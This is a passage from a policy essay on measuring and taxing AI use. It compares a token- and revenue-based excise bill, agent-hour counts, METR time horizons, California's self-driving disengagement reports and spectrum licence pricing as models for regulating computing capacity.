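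A fixed charge has one advantage for Cuban's side of the argument, which is that it would not fall as AI became cheaper, while a percentage levy would shrink towards nothing. However, the levy on a given amount of human work would stay the same only if a million tokens replaced the same amount of work each year, and that amount depends on the model and the task.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

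Casar's bill, H.R. 10044, avoids a plain count by taxing what tokens are worth. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would impose an annual excise tax on companies that develop, modify or sell access to certain foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI services. It excludes some research and nonprofit uses. A covered company would calculate two amounts and pay the larger:

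Tax = the larger of 2% × *V* and 3% × *R*

Here *V* is the fair market value of the tokens the company processed, and *R* is what it received for AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies. These rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and the tax would start one year after the bill became law. Casar introduced the bill on 6 August 2026, and the U.S. House of Representatives record shows it went to the committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means.

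At these rates, the amount from the token side is larger only if *V* is more than 1.5 times *R*. The following companies all use the same rules.

| Company's business | *V* | *R* | 2% of *V* | 3% of *R* | Tax due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells every token at the market price | $100m | $100m | $2.0m | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| Also gives away tokens worth $40m | $140m | $100m | $2.8m | $3.0m | $3.0m |
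| Gives away tokens worth $80m instead | $180m | $100m | $3.6m | $3.0m | $3.6m |
| Sells flat subscriptions to heavy users | $300m | $100m | $6.0m | $3.0m | $6.0m |
| Uses its model only internally | $100m | $0 | $2.0m | $0 | $2.0m |

For a company that sells all its tokens at the market price, the "token tax" is a 3% tax on revenue. A company can give away tokens worth up to half its sales without paying more. The token-based part of the tax matters for companies with large free services, cheap subscriptions or heavy use of their own models. Osmonbekov reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has also suggested 3%. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would accept 10% on its token use.

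The bill's formula uses tokens "processed", which would include free and internal use, but a summary from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar refers to the tokens that companies "sell". If only sales counted, a company could give away any number of tokens, or use them internally, without adding to *V*, and the token side of the formula would rarely exceed the revenue side, except perhaps for subscriptions.

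Casar gave a different reason for having two measurements. He told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, that companies might escape the tax by rapidly changing the definition of a token, and that taxing the higher of the two amounts would prevent this. In May, writing in The American Prospect, he wanted to combine the number of tokens with the computing power used to train and run models, also to stop companies from gaming the count. The worry makes sense for a levy on the number of tokens, but the bill taxes market value. If a company makes its tokens twice as long and charges twice as much for each, *V* doesn't change. The revenue test seems more useful as a check on how the company values its tokens, and the token test as a way to tax AI use that brings in no revenue.

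Valuing those tokens would be the hard part. A provider may publish one price, give large customers a discount, and charge much less for cached input. For a free chatbot, officials would have to decide which of these prices applied. A model that a company keeps for itself has no price, and its owner would presumably argue that the nearest comparison was a cheap open-weight model. The token count also matters again when tokens aren't sold, because there is no price per token that can rise to offset a lower count. Norm values for each type of model could help, but they would need the same constant updating as norm rates.

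The rules on affiliates cover sales between related companies. Suppose an AI company supplies its own advertising subsidiary with tokens worth $50 million and charges $1 million. Without these rules, the sale might not count as revenue at all. With them, it adds to *R*, but would add only $30,000 to the tax if officials accepted the stated price. The token side would use the fair market value of $50 million and add $1 million to the tax. The two halves of the bill work together best in a case like this, provided the company has enough other untaxed token use for the token side to apply.

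For open-weight models, the company that deploys the model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, which may be hard to prove. A bank or shop that runs a model internally earns no AI revenue, so its *R* is zero and its tax depends entirely on tokens. The tax would therefore rely most heavily on the token count where only the firm has the records. A bank that processed a trillion tokens a year, worth 50 cents per million, would owe $10,000, which could easily be less than the cost of checking its logs.

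### Rates that rise with unemployment

Both percentages would rise if unemployment went above 5%. The bill uses the U-4 measure of unemployment, which also counts people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there is none for them. U-4 normally runs a few tenths of a point above the headline rate, which was 4.4% when Muresianu wrote *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* for the Tax Foundation. An ordinary downturn could therefore push both percentages up.

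This reading is unusually safe from avoidance because no company could lower it by changing its accounts, but it is a poor measure of AI's effects. A banking crisis or a rise in interest rates would raise the tax on AI even if nobody had lost a job to AI. Conversely, a bookkeeper who loses her job to an AI agent and finds part-time work at half the pay counts as employed, so her loss would not raise the rate. The bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2031 to study effects such as lower pay, shorter hours and temporary work, but most of what the study measured would not affect the tax rate.

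The cause of unemployment matters less if the tax is meant to pay for jobs. All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would make grants to create jobs in areas such as child care and housing. Up to 20% of the fund would be available for training each year. People need such jobs after a banking crisis too, but it would still be odd to make AI companies pay more because of one. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, but a normal recession probably wouldn't qualify.

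### Objections to the bill

Holtz-Eakin's complaint that nobody can identify one token is weaker against this design. Leddy reports that the bill defines tokens as discrete units of data, which could describe a letter or a whole paragraph. That vagueness would make a fixed charge per token unworkable. It matters less for a tax on value, because a customer pays the same however the provider divides the text, and the revenue test doesn't use tokens. Holtz-Eakin's complaint still applies to free and internal use.

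Some economists would rather tax profits than a business input. Casar replied in the TaxProf Blog excerpt that profits may have nothing to do with AI, while revenue from a direct tax would grow as AI use and unemployment grew. He is right about profits, but he assumes that more AI use means fewer jobs. AI sales could also grow because hospitals use models to read scans that nobody had time to read before.

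Ramzanali, who endorsed the bill in Casar's press release, gives a more practical reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A company with $10 billion in AI revenue and $12 billion in costs would owe nothing under a tax on profits and $300 million under the bill. Opponents could answer that the bill takes money from companies that have not yet made a profit, and that the profits are at the firms that sell them chips and computing. Which argument is better depends on whether the losses come from a weak business or from heavy investment in a strong one.

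According to Muresianu, the tax system doesn't favour automation, because employers can deduct wages in full while the law has usually made them spread deductions for equipment over several years. This doesn't address Casar's complaint, which is about payroll taxes.

But the bill would do very little to offset the payroll taxes that an employer saves. Suppose the day and a half that a person would need for the 400 invoices costs $300 in wages. The employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes, at 7.65%, is about $23. Using AI for the same job costs $4.24, and a 3% tax on that is 13 cents. To match the payroll tax, the tax rate on AI would have to exceed 500%. At the starting rates, the bill would cancel about half of one per cent of the saving, and hardly any employer would change its plans for that. The same arithmetic weakens opponents' claim that the tax would seriously slow adoption.

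Muresianu also thinks it is a mistake to design taxes for an extreme outcome when there is so little evidence of mass job losses. Casar would rather have the programme ready, even if the crisis never comes, than risk being unprepared. Starting the tax at low rates and raising them later is a reasonable compromise. It would let officials find the flaws in their valuations while little money was at stake. However, companies would have to keep records and argue over the value of their tokens from the first year, whatever happened to unemployment.

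In Leddy's account, Gordon and Patel warn that a specific tax on AI would slow its adoption without raising enough to deal with the national debt. The bill aims only to fund jobs, but its revenue may be too small for that as well. If covered companies took in $100 billion a year, the 3% rate would raise $3 billion. The grants have to pay for full-time jobs with health insurance comparable to that of federal employees and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. At $75,000 per job, $3 billion would pay for 40,000 jobs. One percentage point of unemployment is about 1.7 million people, and employing them all would cost about $128 billion, more than the companies' entire revenue. If AI had put that many people out of work, AI sales would probably be far higher, and the tax rate would be higher too. At a 10% rate, paying for those 1.7 million jobs would take almost $1.3 trillion in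 annual AI revenue.

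## Agent-hours

Employers pay most bookkeepers for their time, so a government that wanted to treat AI agents like workers might count agent-hours, the number of agents multiplied by the time each one runs. No levy yet appears to work this way. The federal bills from Casar, Kelly, Salinas and Sanders don't count agents or their running time, and neither does Wyden's plan. The closest headings in Ramzanali's catalogue are taxes on robots and robotaxis, which an inspector can count because they are separate machines. Kelly's bill puts a price on "computational processing", but a Bloomberg Tax column quoted by the tax writer Andrew Leahey (2026) found that the bill defines one unit as 10 kilobytes of data. At about four bytes per token, the two million tokens in the bookkeeping firm's job would come to about 800 units, however long the agent took, while a one-gigabyte video would come to 100,000.

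### When the clock runs

A rule would have to specify whether waiting counts. If the firm's agent asks the client about a missing invoice and the client takes an hour to reply, the agent does nothing in that hour, but its program may stay open. Cognition, which makes a programming agent called Devin, charges almost nothing while Devin waits for a user's answer or for software tests to finish. Devin normally goes to sleep after five minutes of inactivity, but large customers can ask for any limit from 5 to 120 minutes. If a government counted all the time an agent was awake, twelve one-hour waits would add one agent-hour under the shortest limit and twelve under the longest, for the same work.

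Agents also start other agents. If the firm's agent hands the invoices to four helpers and waits half an hour while they work in parallel, the job takes two agent-hours when only the helpers' time counts. It takes two and a half if the first agent's waiting counts too, and half an agent-hour if the helpers count as part of the first agent. A helper may be a separate program or another request to the same model with different instructions, and a developer can switch between these designs without the customer noticing.

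The start and end of a run are also unclear. An agent that spends two minutes every hour checking for new invoices runs for 48 minutes a day if each check counts as a run, or 24 hours a day if a run lasts until someone switches the agent off.

### Splitting a job and speeding it up

Suppose lawmakers settle all this. The firm now has a bigger job that takes one agent ten hours. It could divide the job among ten agents that work for an hour each, then move them to chips that are twice as fast. The last two columns compare a levy of 10 cents per agent-hour with a fee of 10 cents per run.

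| Arrangement | Agents | Hours each | Agent-hours | Levy | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long run | 1 | 10 | 10 | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Ten short runs | 10 | 1 | 10 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Ten short runs, faster chips | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

Splitting the job doesn't change the agent-hours, but it would get around a rule that applied only to runs of more than, say, eight hours. Chips that are twice as fast would halve the levy, although the agents would process the same invoices and displace the same amount of human work. The firm wouldn't have to buy the chips itself, because some providers charge more to run the same model faster. Firms that can afford faster processing would therefore pay less levy for the same work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of test results from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives no exact running times for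 agents because they vary widely between providers and set-ups.

Some jobs are hard to split. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A rule about long runs would apply to an agent debugging such a system but not to ten agents matching invoices, regardless of which was more worrying.

### The units that companies use

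Companies that sell agents choose their own units, and few simply count hours. Cognition bills large customers for its agent, Devin, in "agent compute units", at a rate set in each customer's order form. The number of units depends mostly on how many actions Devin takes and how complex they are, and machine time is typically a small part of the total. A session on Windows uses about 9% more units than the same session on Linux. Some smaller plans draw on a quota instead, and customers on them can link a ChatGPT subscription so that their use of OpenAI's models counts towards that subscription. This lowers their recorded Devin usage even though Devin does the same amount of work.

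Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* defines its unit as one discrete task an agent completes, which can be a prompt processed, a chain of reasoning completed or a tool used. By this definition, an agent that reads a request, reasons about it and opens a bank file has done three units. If it has to open the file five times, it has apparently done seven. Salesforce's *The Agentic Work Unit* reports 771 million units in one quarter and 1.6 billion in the next. Customers may have given the agents twice as much work, or the agents may have used more tools for each job. Salesforce presents the count as evidence of growth, so it has a reason to prefer a high count, whereas a taxpayer would want a low one.

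UiPath, which sells office-automation software, has long licensed its unattended robots by the number of jobs that can run at once. A customer pays the same whether that capacity is busy all night or idle, so the licence is easy to check but is a poor measure of use.

When Anthropic introduced weekly caps in August 2025, it told subscribers to its $200 plan to expect 240 to 480 hours a week with its Sonnet 4 model and 24 to 40 with the larger Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so nobody could reach even the lower Sonnet figure without running agents in parallel. These were in effect agent-hours, but they were only estimates of how long an allowance would last, and the top of the Sonnet range was double the bottom.

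### Hours a person would need

A levy aimed at lost jobs would be better based on how long a person would have taken to do the work than on how long the agent ran. METR measures AI systems by how long tasks take people, but people often mistake its results for the time an agent can run alone.

METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

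*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. If *h* is 40 hours and β is 1, the agent should complete 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks. These hours all measure a person's working time, not machine time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

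AI time horizons have grown so fast that METR has struggled to find long enough tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the time, METR's suite of about 230 tasks had none longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026). By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

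In November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. Models did much worse where the work needed judgement. They also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

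The trend in time horizons is more dependable than any single estimate of a horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be 17 hours or 92. An error of that size would matter a lot to someone taxed on the horizon, though it hardly affects whether AI is judged to be improving quickly.

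Human hours also measure difficulty unevenly. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation rather than from METR's measurements, but a horizon from one set of tasks is still a poor guide to ordinary work such as bookkeeping.

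Even a perfectly measured horizon would not let officials convert agent-hours into human hours, because it shows which jobs a model can do, not how fast it does them. If an agent spends two hours on a job that would take a person twelve, each agent-hour replaces six human hours, whether the model's horizon is 12 hours or 120. Officials would need to know how long each kind of job takes a person, and then a wage to value that time.

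### What California learned from counting miles

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report the miles they drive in autonomous mode and the number of "disengagements". The rules defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately.

The miles were easy to count because cars have odometers. The disengagements were harder because somebody had to decide what safety required. Google's first report listed 341 disengagements over 424,331 miles, or one every 1,244 miles. Google also explained that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons that it didn't count. When a driver took over, Google used a simulator to judge whether the car would have been safe without the driver. This was a sensible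 way to apply the definition, but it meant the company being assessed chose which events counted.

Journalists and investors used the reports to rank companies. Baidu went from one disengagement every 206 miles in 2018 to one every 18,050 in 2019, ahead of Waymo's 13,219. Its cars may have improved, but easier routes or a narrower reading of the definition would also raise the figure, and outsiders couldn't tell which had happened. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, argued in 2020 that disengagements didn't show whether a car was ready for the public. Publishing the rate could also reduce safety by making a company slower to tell its drivers to take over.

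Some companies disputed whether the rules covered them. In 2016, Uber put cars on the streets of San Francisco without a test permit and argued that they weren't autonomous, because a person had to monitor them constantly. The state revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Tesla reported only about 12 autonomous miles in California for 2019, while its customers drove much further with its driver-assistance software, which the rules didn't cover. If a rule defined an agent as a model that works "with little human direction", a firm could similarly have an employee click "approve" every few minutes and claim that it had no agents.

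California's disengagement reports cover testing, so a company no longer has to report disengagements in the same way once its cars move to commercial service. In April 2025, the state's motor vehicle department proposed replacing the reports with data on events that are more specific and can be measured with less interpretation, including system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck in the road.

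Since 2021, the federal government has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance, but not the miles driven. In the first batch of data, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes with driver assistance. Tesla also had many cars with the software and better ways to learn about crashes, so nobody could tell from those numbers whether its system was more dangerous than its rivals'.

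### Identifiers and registers

A state can count test miles because it knows which cars exist and each has a number plate. Software agents have no equivalent that every company uses. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual instances of a system, such as one user's session with a chatbot, rather than for the model as a whole. Agent-hours need identifiers for instances because a single model may run as a million agents. *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues the same year, combined identifiers with activity logs and real-time monitoring. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending the protocols that people already use to log in to websites, so that an agent could prove who had authorised it. Microsoft has begun to give agents identities in the directory where companies manage their employees' accounts.

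These schemes are mainly meant to establish who is responsible for an agent, and they would not produce a count of hours alone. To count hours, they would also need to record a start and end time for each identifier and set a rule on whether helper agents get separate identifiers. A public register of every agent would be impractical if agents start and stop within seconds. A government could more easily register the organisations that deploy agents and require them to keep a log of each run.

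Identifiers could also give agent-hours the second record they lack. If the bookkeeping firm's agent had to show its identifier whenever it opened the client's bank file, the bank would have a record of each time it did so. An inspector could then catch a firm that falsely claimed its agent was switched off at those times. The bank's record would give only a minimum, because it would not show the hours the agent worked inside the firm's own systems. An agent that ran on an open-weight model and never contacted anyone else would leave no outside record.

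### Agent-hours as a denominator

Agent-hours are probably best used as the denominator of an incident rate, as miles are for cars. A bare count of incidents would make the company with the most agents look the most dangerous. If a company's agents cause three serious incidents in 600,000 agent-hours, its rate is five per million agent-hours.

If the company moved to chips that were twice as fast, its agents would do the same work and cause the same three incidents in half the time, 300,000 hours, so the incident rate would double to ten per million hours. Counting idle time would lower the rate. A regulator could use it to compare the same company's agents before and after a change in their safeguards, provided the hardware stayed the same, but to compare companies it would also need the number of jobs or actions.

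Showing that serious incidents are rare takes many agent-hours. If a company records no incidents, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3 divided by the number of hours. Showing that agents cause less than one serious incident per million hours would therefore take three million hours without a serious incident, or 1,000 agents running day and night for 125 days. This calculation treats each hour as an independent test, but copies of one model share the same flaws. A thousand copies might all behave well for months and then fail together, and the regulator would have to decide whether to count that as one incident or 1,000.

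Agent-hours could also show how thinly a firm spreads its supervisors. If one employee spends eight hours checking 50 agents that run throughout that time, the firm has 50 agent-hours for every hour of human review. A regulator might ask a hospital to report that ratio, or cap it as a condition of a licence. Faster chips would again lower the ratio without reducing the amount of work the employee has to check.

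A tax on agent-hours would encourage firms to log too few hours, while a published rate of incidents per agent-hour would encourage them to log too many. A regulator could set these incentives against each other by using the same log to charge a small hourly fee and to calculate the published rate. A firm that added idle hours to lower its incident rate would then pay the fee on those hours.

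## How spectrum licences measure permission to transmit

A mobile licence lets an operator transmit on a band of frequencies within a set area and power limit, usually for a term of years. The operator pays the same however much traffic it carries within those limits, even if it carries none. Because radio regulators don't charge mobile networks for use, they avoid most of the disputes that a charge per agent-hour would invite, since a firm paying that charge has a reason to dispute every hour in its log.

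These limits are easier to check than the amount of traffic. An inspector with a receiver can drive past a mast and measure its frequencies and signal strength without learning what anyone said or how many calls were in progress. Unlicensed transmitters are hard to hide, because a signal strong enough to reach its audience can also reach an inspector.

Capacity is also closely tied to the harm a station can cause. Two stations that transmit on the same frequency in the same town can interfere with each other, so a station that uses a frequency in one place, at a certain power, can keep others from using it there. An extra call on a half-empty network barely affects other users, so a charge per call would discourage it for no good reason.

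### The MHz-pop

The industry compares licences in MHz-pops. A megahertz (MHz) is a unit of bandwidth, and a "pop" is a person living in the licence area:

MHz-pops = bandwidth in MHz × population of the area

In June 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio, sold 200 licences for $3.57 billion. One licence covered 10 MHz in Chicago, half for phones to transmit on and half for masts. Hill's *Verizon the biggest winner in AWS-3 spectrum auction* gives the area's population as 8,445,866. Multiplying the bandwidth by the population gives about 84.5 million MHz-pops. Inside Towers' *AWS-3 Auction Concludes with All 200 Licenses Sold* gives the price as just over $339 million, or about $4.01 per MHz-pop.

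The average price was $2.53, according to an analyst quoted in Fierce Network's *AWS-3 auction concludes, topping $3.5B*, and prices ranged from 15 cents in American Samoa to $5.67 in Honolulu. Bidders pay more in dense cities, where a mast reaches more customers than in the countryside, and for frequencies that fill a gap in their holdings. Under the auction rules in the Federal Register (2025), buyers in one of the bands must accept interference from federal agencies that still use it.

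The FCC doesn't treat all MHz-pops as equal. For paired licences like Chicago's, it set minimum bids of 1 cent per MHz-pop in areas with fewer than 300,000 people, 2 cents in areas with up to a million and 5 cents in larger ones. Chicago's minimum was therefore about $4.2 million, and the licence sold for 80 times that. Hill reports that SpaceX paid $8.4 million for a licence in the Gulf of Mexico, where it lands rockets. Nobody lives there, so the licence contains no MHz-pops, and a levy on MHz-pops would have collected nothing from it.

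### Charging what the next-best user would pay

An auction sets a price once, but the best use of a frequency can change over the next twenty years. Britain deals with this through administered incentive pricing, which charges a licence holder roughly what the next-best user would pay. Suppose an operator earns £3 million a year from a block of spectrum and a rival would pay £1 million a year for it. The operator pays a fee of £1 million and keeps the block. If its earnings fall to £800,000, it does better by returning the block or selling it to the rival.

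Nobody can observe what the rival would pay, so Ofcom, the British communications regulator, estimates it from auctions. Ofcom's *Review of Annual Licence Fees* (2024) valued a 20-year licence for 1 MHz in the 900 MHz band at £17.2 million. Ofcom converts this to a yearly fee by multiplying it by an "annualisation rate", chosen so that an operator would be indifferent between paying everything at once and paying over 20 years. Without interest, the rate would be 5%. Ofcom proposed 6.38%, which gave a yearly fee of £1.097 million per MHz.

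In its final decision, Ofcom (2025) cut the estimated values by 5% and lowered the rate to 6.33% (ISPreview, *Ofcom Cuts UK Mobile Licence Fees for 900MHz and 1800MHz by GBP60m*, 2025). The 900 MHz calculation therefore became about £16.3 million × 6.33%, or £1.032 million.

| Band | Estimated value per MHz, 2024 | Proposed yearly fee | Final yearly fee | Change from old fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
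| 900 MHz | £17.2m | £1.097m | £1.032m | −26% |
| 1800 MHz | £12.7m | £0.810m | £0.760m | −26% |
| 2100 MHz | £12.0m | £0.766m | £0.722m | +6% |

Vodafone's 34.8 MHz in the lowest band would cost it about £35.9 million a year, down from £48.5 million, however many calls it carried. The operators' combined bill fell from around £325 million to £265 million. All three bands serve the same national population, so population does not explain the differences between them. Lower frequencies travel further and pass through walls better, so an operator needs fewer masts.

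The estimates are open to argument. For the 1800 and 2100 MHz bands, Ofcom used British auction prices for lower and higher frequencies as bounds, then used European auctions to judge where each band should fall between them. The operator BT/EE had asked for the review partly because the old 1800 MHz fee was 49% above the 2100 MHz fee. Virgin Media O2 complained in its *Ofcom Review of Annual Licence Fees Consultation* (2025) that fees had risen with inflation while market values fell. Another operator, Three, wanted the fees abolished.

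A reasonable argument supports Three's position. An operator that can sell its spectrum already gives up the sale price by keeping it, so it has a reason to sell unused frequencies even if the fee is zero. This incentive depends on trading being easy, and until recently an operator had to pay all the year's instalments before it could trade. Ofcom's *Decision to amend the Mobile Trading Regulations* (2025) removed that requirement. As trading works better, the fee adds less to the incentive to sell and becomes more a way to raise money.

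Ofcom is nevertheless extending the approach to ground stations for low-orbit satellites, which previously paid a fee based on administrative costs (*Updating fees for Satellite Gateways*, 2026). For fixed radio links between two points, the fee formula in Ofcom's *The Wireless Telegraphy (Licence Charges) Regulations 2020* (2020) includes factors for frequency band, path length and the link's availability, but the fee does not depend on how much the link is used.

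### Build-out duties

A licence that charges nothing for use also lets a company hold frequencies it doesn't need, perhaps to resell them or to keep a rival out. American licences therefore often carry build-out duties. RCR Wireless' *Auction 96* reports that winners of one block had to cover 40% of the population in their areas within four years and 70% within ten. Next TV's *T-Mobile Cleans Up in FCC’s 2.5-GHz Spectrum Auction* reports that winners in a later auction had to provide a signal over 50% of the land within four years and 80% within eight. An operator can meet a population target by building in cities and ignoring the countryside, and can meet either kind of target without having any customers.

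Some duties to provide service were very light. For certain high-frequency licences, the FCC accepted four permanent point-to-point links per million people as evidence of substantial service. In an area with Chicago's population, 34 links would have been enough.

Straight Path Communications, which held about a thousand such licences, did not do even that, according to an anonymous report in 2015. The report alleged that the company had kept its licences by telling the FCC about equipment it had never installed or had soon removed. In a 2017 settlement, Straight Path agreed to pay $15 million, surrender 196 licences and give the Treasury a fifth of the proceeds from selling the rest. Verizon then bought the company for about $3.1 billion. The licences had become extremely valuable for 5G although hardly anyone was using them, and the owners did well even after the penalties.

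Before the 2026 auction, one company asked for a two-year deadline to discourage speculative bidding. Four others objected, and FCC staff replied that they had no authority to change the rule at that stage. A similar duty to use AI capacity would be a bad idea if the licence was meant to limit harm. A company could run pointless work to avoid losing unused capacity, much as the HFC-23 factories made gas in order to burn it.

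### Interference temperature

Power limits protect receivers only indirectly. The same transmitter can ruin reception in the house next door and bother nobody in an empty valley. In November 2003, the FCC proposed to regulate the total unwanted energy arriving at a receiver instead, in a unit called interference temperature:

*T* = *P* / (*kB*)

Here *P* is the unwanted power at the receiver in watts, *B* is the bandwidth in hertz and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup>, which converts energy to temperature. The unit is a temperature because objects emit radio noise in proportion to their temperature. If a tenth of a trillionth of a watt reaches a receiver across 10 MHz, *T* is about 725 kelvin. If the limit were 1,000 kelvin, new devices could share the band as long as together they added no more than 275 kelvin.

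Interference temperature adds up interference from every source, and it tracks harm to receivers closely. A limit based on it would also let newcomers use room that fixed power limits leave empty. But a device would need the temperature at receivers it couldn't detect, since many receivers only listen. It would also need information about what every other newcomer was doing, because the limit applies to the total. Nobody could therefore work out what an individual transmitter was allowed to do.

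The FCC abandoned the interference temperature approach in May 2007. Its order, *Establishment of an Interference Temperature Metric to Quantify and Manage Interference* (2007), records that most commenters called the approach unworkable and expected it to increase interference, that its supporters offered no specific technical rules, and that the material had become outdated. Companies already using the bands had little to gain from sharing them, and CommLawBlog's *FCC abandons interference temperature idea* (2007) notes that they vigorously opposed even a simplified trial.

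The FCC expressly closed the case without deciding whether the idea had merit, though CommLawBlog took the order as an admission that it had little. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, blamed the chairman's drive to clear out old proceedings for the closure. That may explain the date, but not why nobody had written a rule that a manufacturer could follow after more than three years.

### Harm-claim thresholds

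A later proposal kept the measurement near the receiver but used it to settle disputes rather than to control transmitters. *Interference Limits Policy* (de Vries, 2013), a white paper from an FCC advisory group, recommended "harm-claim thresholds". TV Technology's *FCC Seeks Feedback on Receiver Standard Alternative* describes these as signal levels that a service must tolerate before it can claim harmful interference.

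Suppose the threshold is 10 units. If a neighbour's signal measures 8, the receiver's owner has to put up with it or buy a better filter. If it measures 12, the owner can complain, and the neighbour may have to turn its power down. Owners can still use any receiver they like, but they can no longer make neighbours limit their signals just because the receiver is poor. Operators of transmitters don't need to calculate a running total for every receiver in range.

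Someone still has to set a number for each threshold, and interested parties disagree about who could do it. ARRL, the American association for amateur radio, argued in 2013 that the thresholds would not work for amateurs. ARRL (2018) added that the FCC could hardly set them without first measuring the background noise, and complained that a study of that noise had apparently been abandoned before it began. De Vries responded to similar doubts in 2022, in comments quoted by Silicon Flatirons, a research centre at the University of Colorado. He said the doubts applied just as much to ordinary FCC rules, and suggested using the thresholds in negotiations first and in binding rules later.

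The existing standard of "harmful interference" is vague. *The Untold History of Harmful Interference* (2025) describes a continuing argument between engineers who want to quantify it and regulators who defend a flexible definition. Some of the regulators admit that the definition's undefined terms make it hard to apply consistently.

### A capacity licence for AI

A government could license AI by capping the number of chips a company may run at once. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 of the chips in the invoice example could process one batch of 400 invoices every second, or about 86,000 batches a day. An inspector would need to count the chips, but wouldn't need the token logs or the customers' files. Agents would be a worse unit, because a chip can serve many agents at once and a developer can merge several agents into one.

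Ansari notes that Amazon and Google already let cloud customers reserve a fixed amount of processing capacity, so a contract between two parties could sometimes support a capacity licence. Cloud companies also restrict some models to approved customers. Ansari likens these access controls to licences, but they don't limit how much a company can run, as a capacity licence would.

The cap would allow more AI use as technology improved. If the provider switched to the distilled model with a tenth of the active parameters, the same chips could process 860,000 batches a day. Spectrum licences also allow more use over time, because newer phones and masts send far more data through each megahertz. This suits Ofcom, which wants the most use out of a limited band, but a regulator that wanted to limit the harm from AI would have to keep lowering the cap.

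A yearly fee per chip would also cost more per hour of use for organisations that use their chips less. At $1,000 a year, the fee comes to 11 cents per hour of use for a chip that runs constantly, but $1.14 for one that a hospital needs a tenth of the time. The hospital could rent chips by the hour instead, but then the cloud company would need the licence, and regulators would have to add up rentals from several clouds to enforce a cap on each user. Foreign computing is a bigger gap in chip licensing because, unlike a radio mast, a data centre in Germany can serve users in Chicago.

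### Whether AI users interfere with one another

Some harms from AI are similar to radio interference. If a power line can deliver 100 megawatts, one data centre drawing 60 causes no trouble, but two would overload the line. A licence to draw a fixed number of megawatts at a particular site would suit that problem well.

Limited human attention is another case. A volunteer who can review ten proposed changes to a software project each day loses little from the first few that AI agents send, but a hundred would crowd out useful work. As with interference temperature, the harm depends on the total that arrives from all senders. The volunteer, however, can count the messages and refuse some, which a radio receiver usually can't do. A rule could borrow the harm-claim threshold and set the rate of automated requests that a public website must tolerate before its owner can complain. A cap on each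 company's chips would do much less to prevent this harm, because the same chips could spread a million requests across a million websites or send them all to one.

Most of the other harms do not come from AI users getting in one another's way. A pensioner loses the same money to a fraudster whether or not anyone else is using AI. Job losses do add up, since a bookkeeper will find it harder to get new work if many others lost their jobs at the same time, but giving one company the exclusive right to automate bookkeeping in Chicago would not protect the bookkeepers there.

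Radio frequencies are naturally scarce, but companies can build more chips, so AI licences would be scarce only if the government capped them. If it auctioned a limited number, companies would bid what they were willing to pay to escape the cap, which could be far more or far less than the harm they cause. The biggest companies would probably buy most of the licences. In the 2026 spectrum auction, Verizon accounted for $3.16 billion of the $3.57 billion total. Exclusive rights make a radio band usable, but for AI they might mainly keep competitors out.

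### Proposals to license computing capacity

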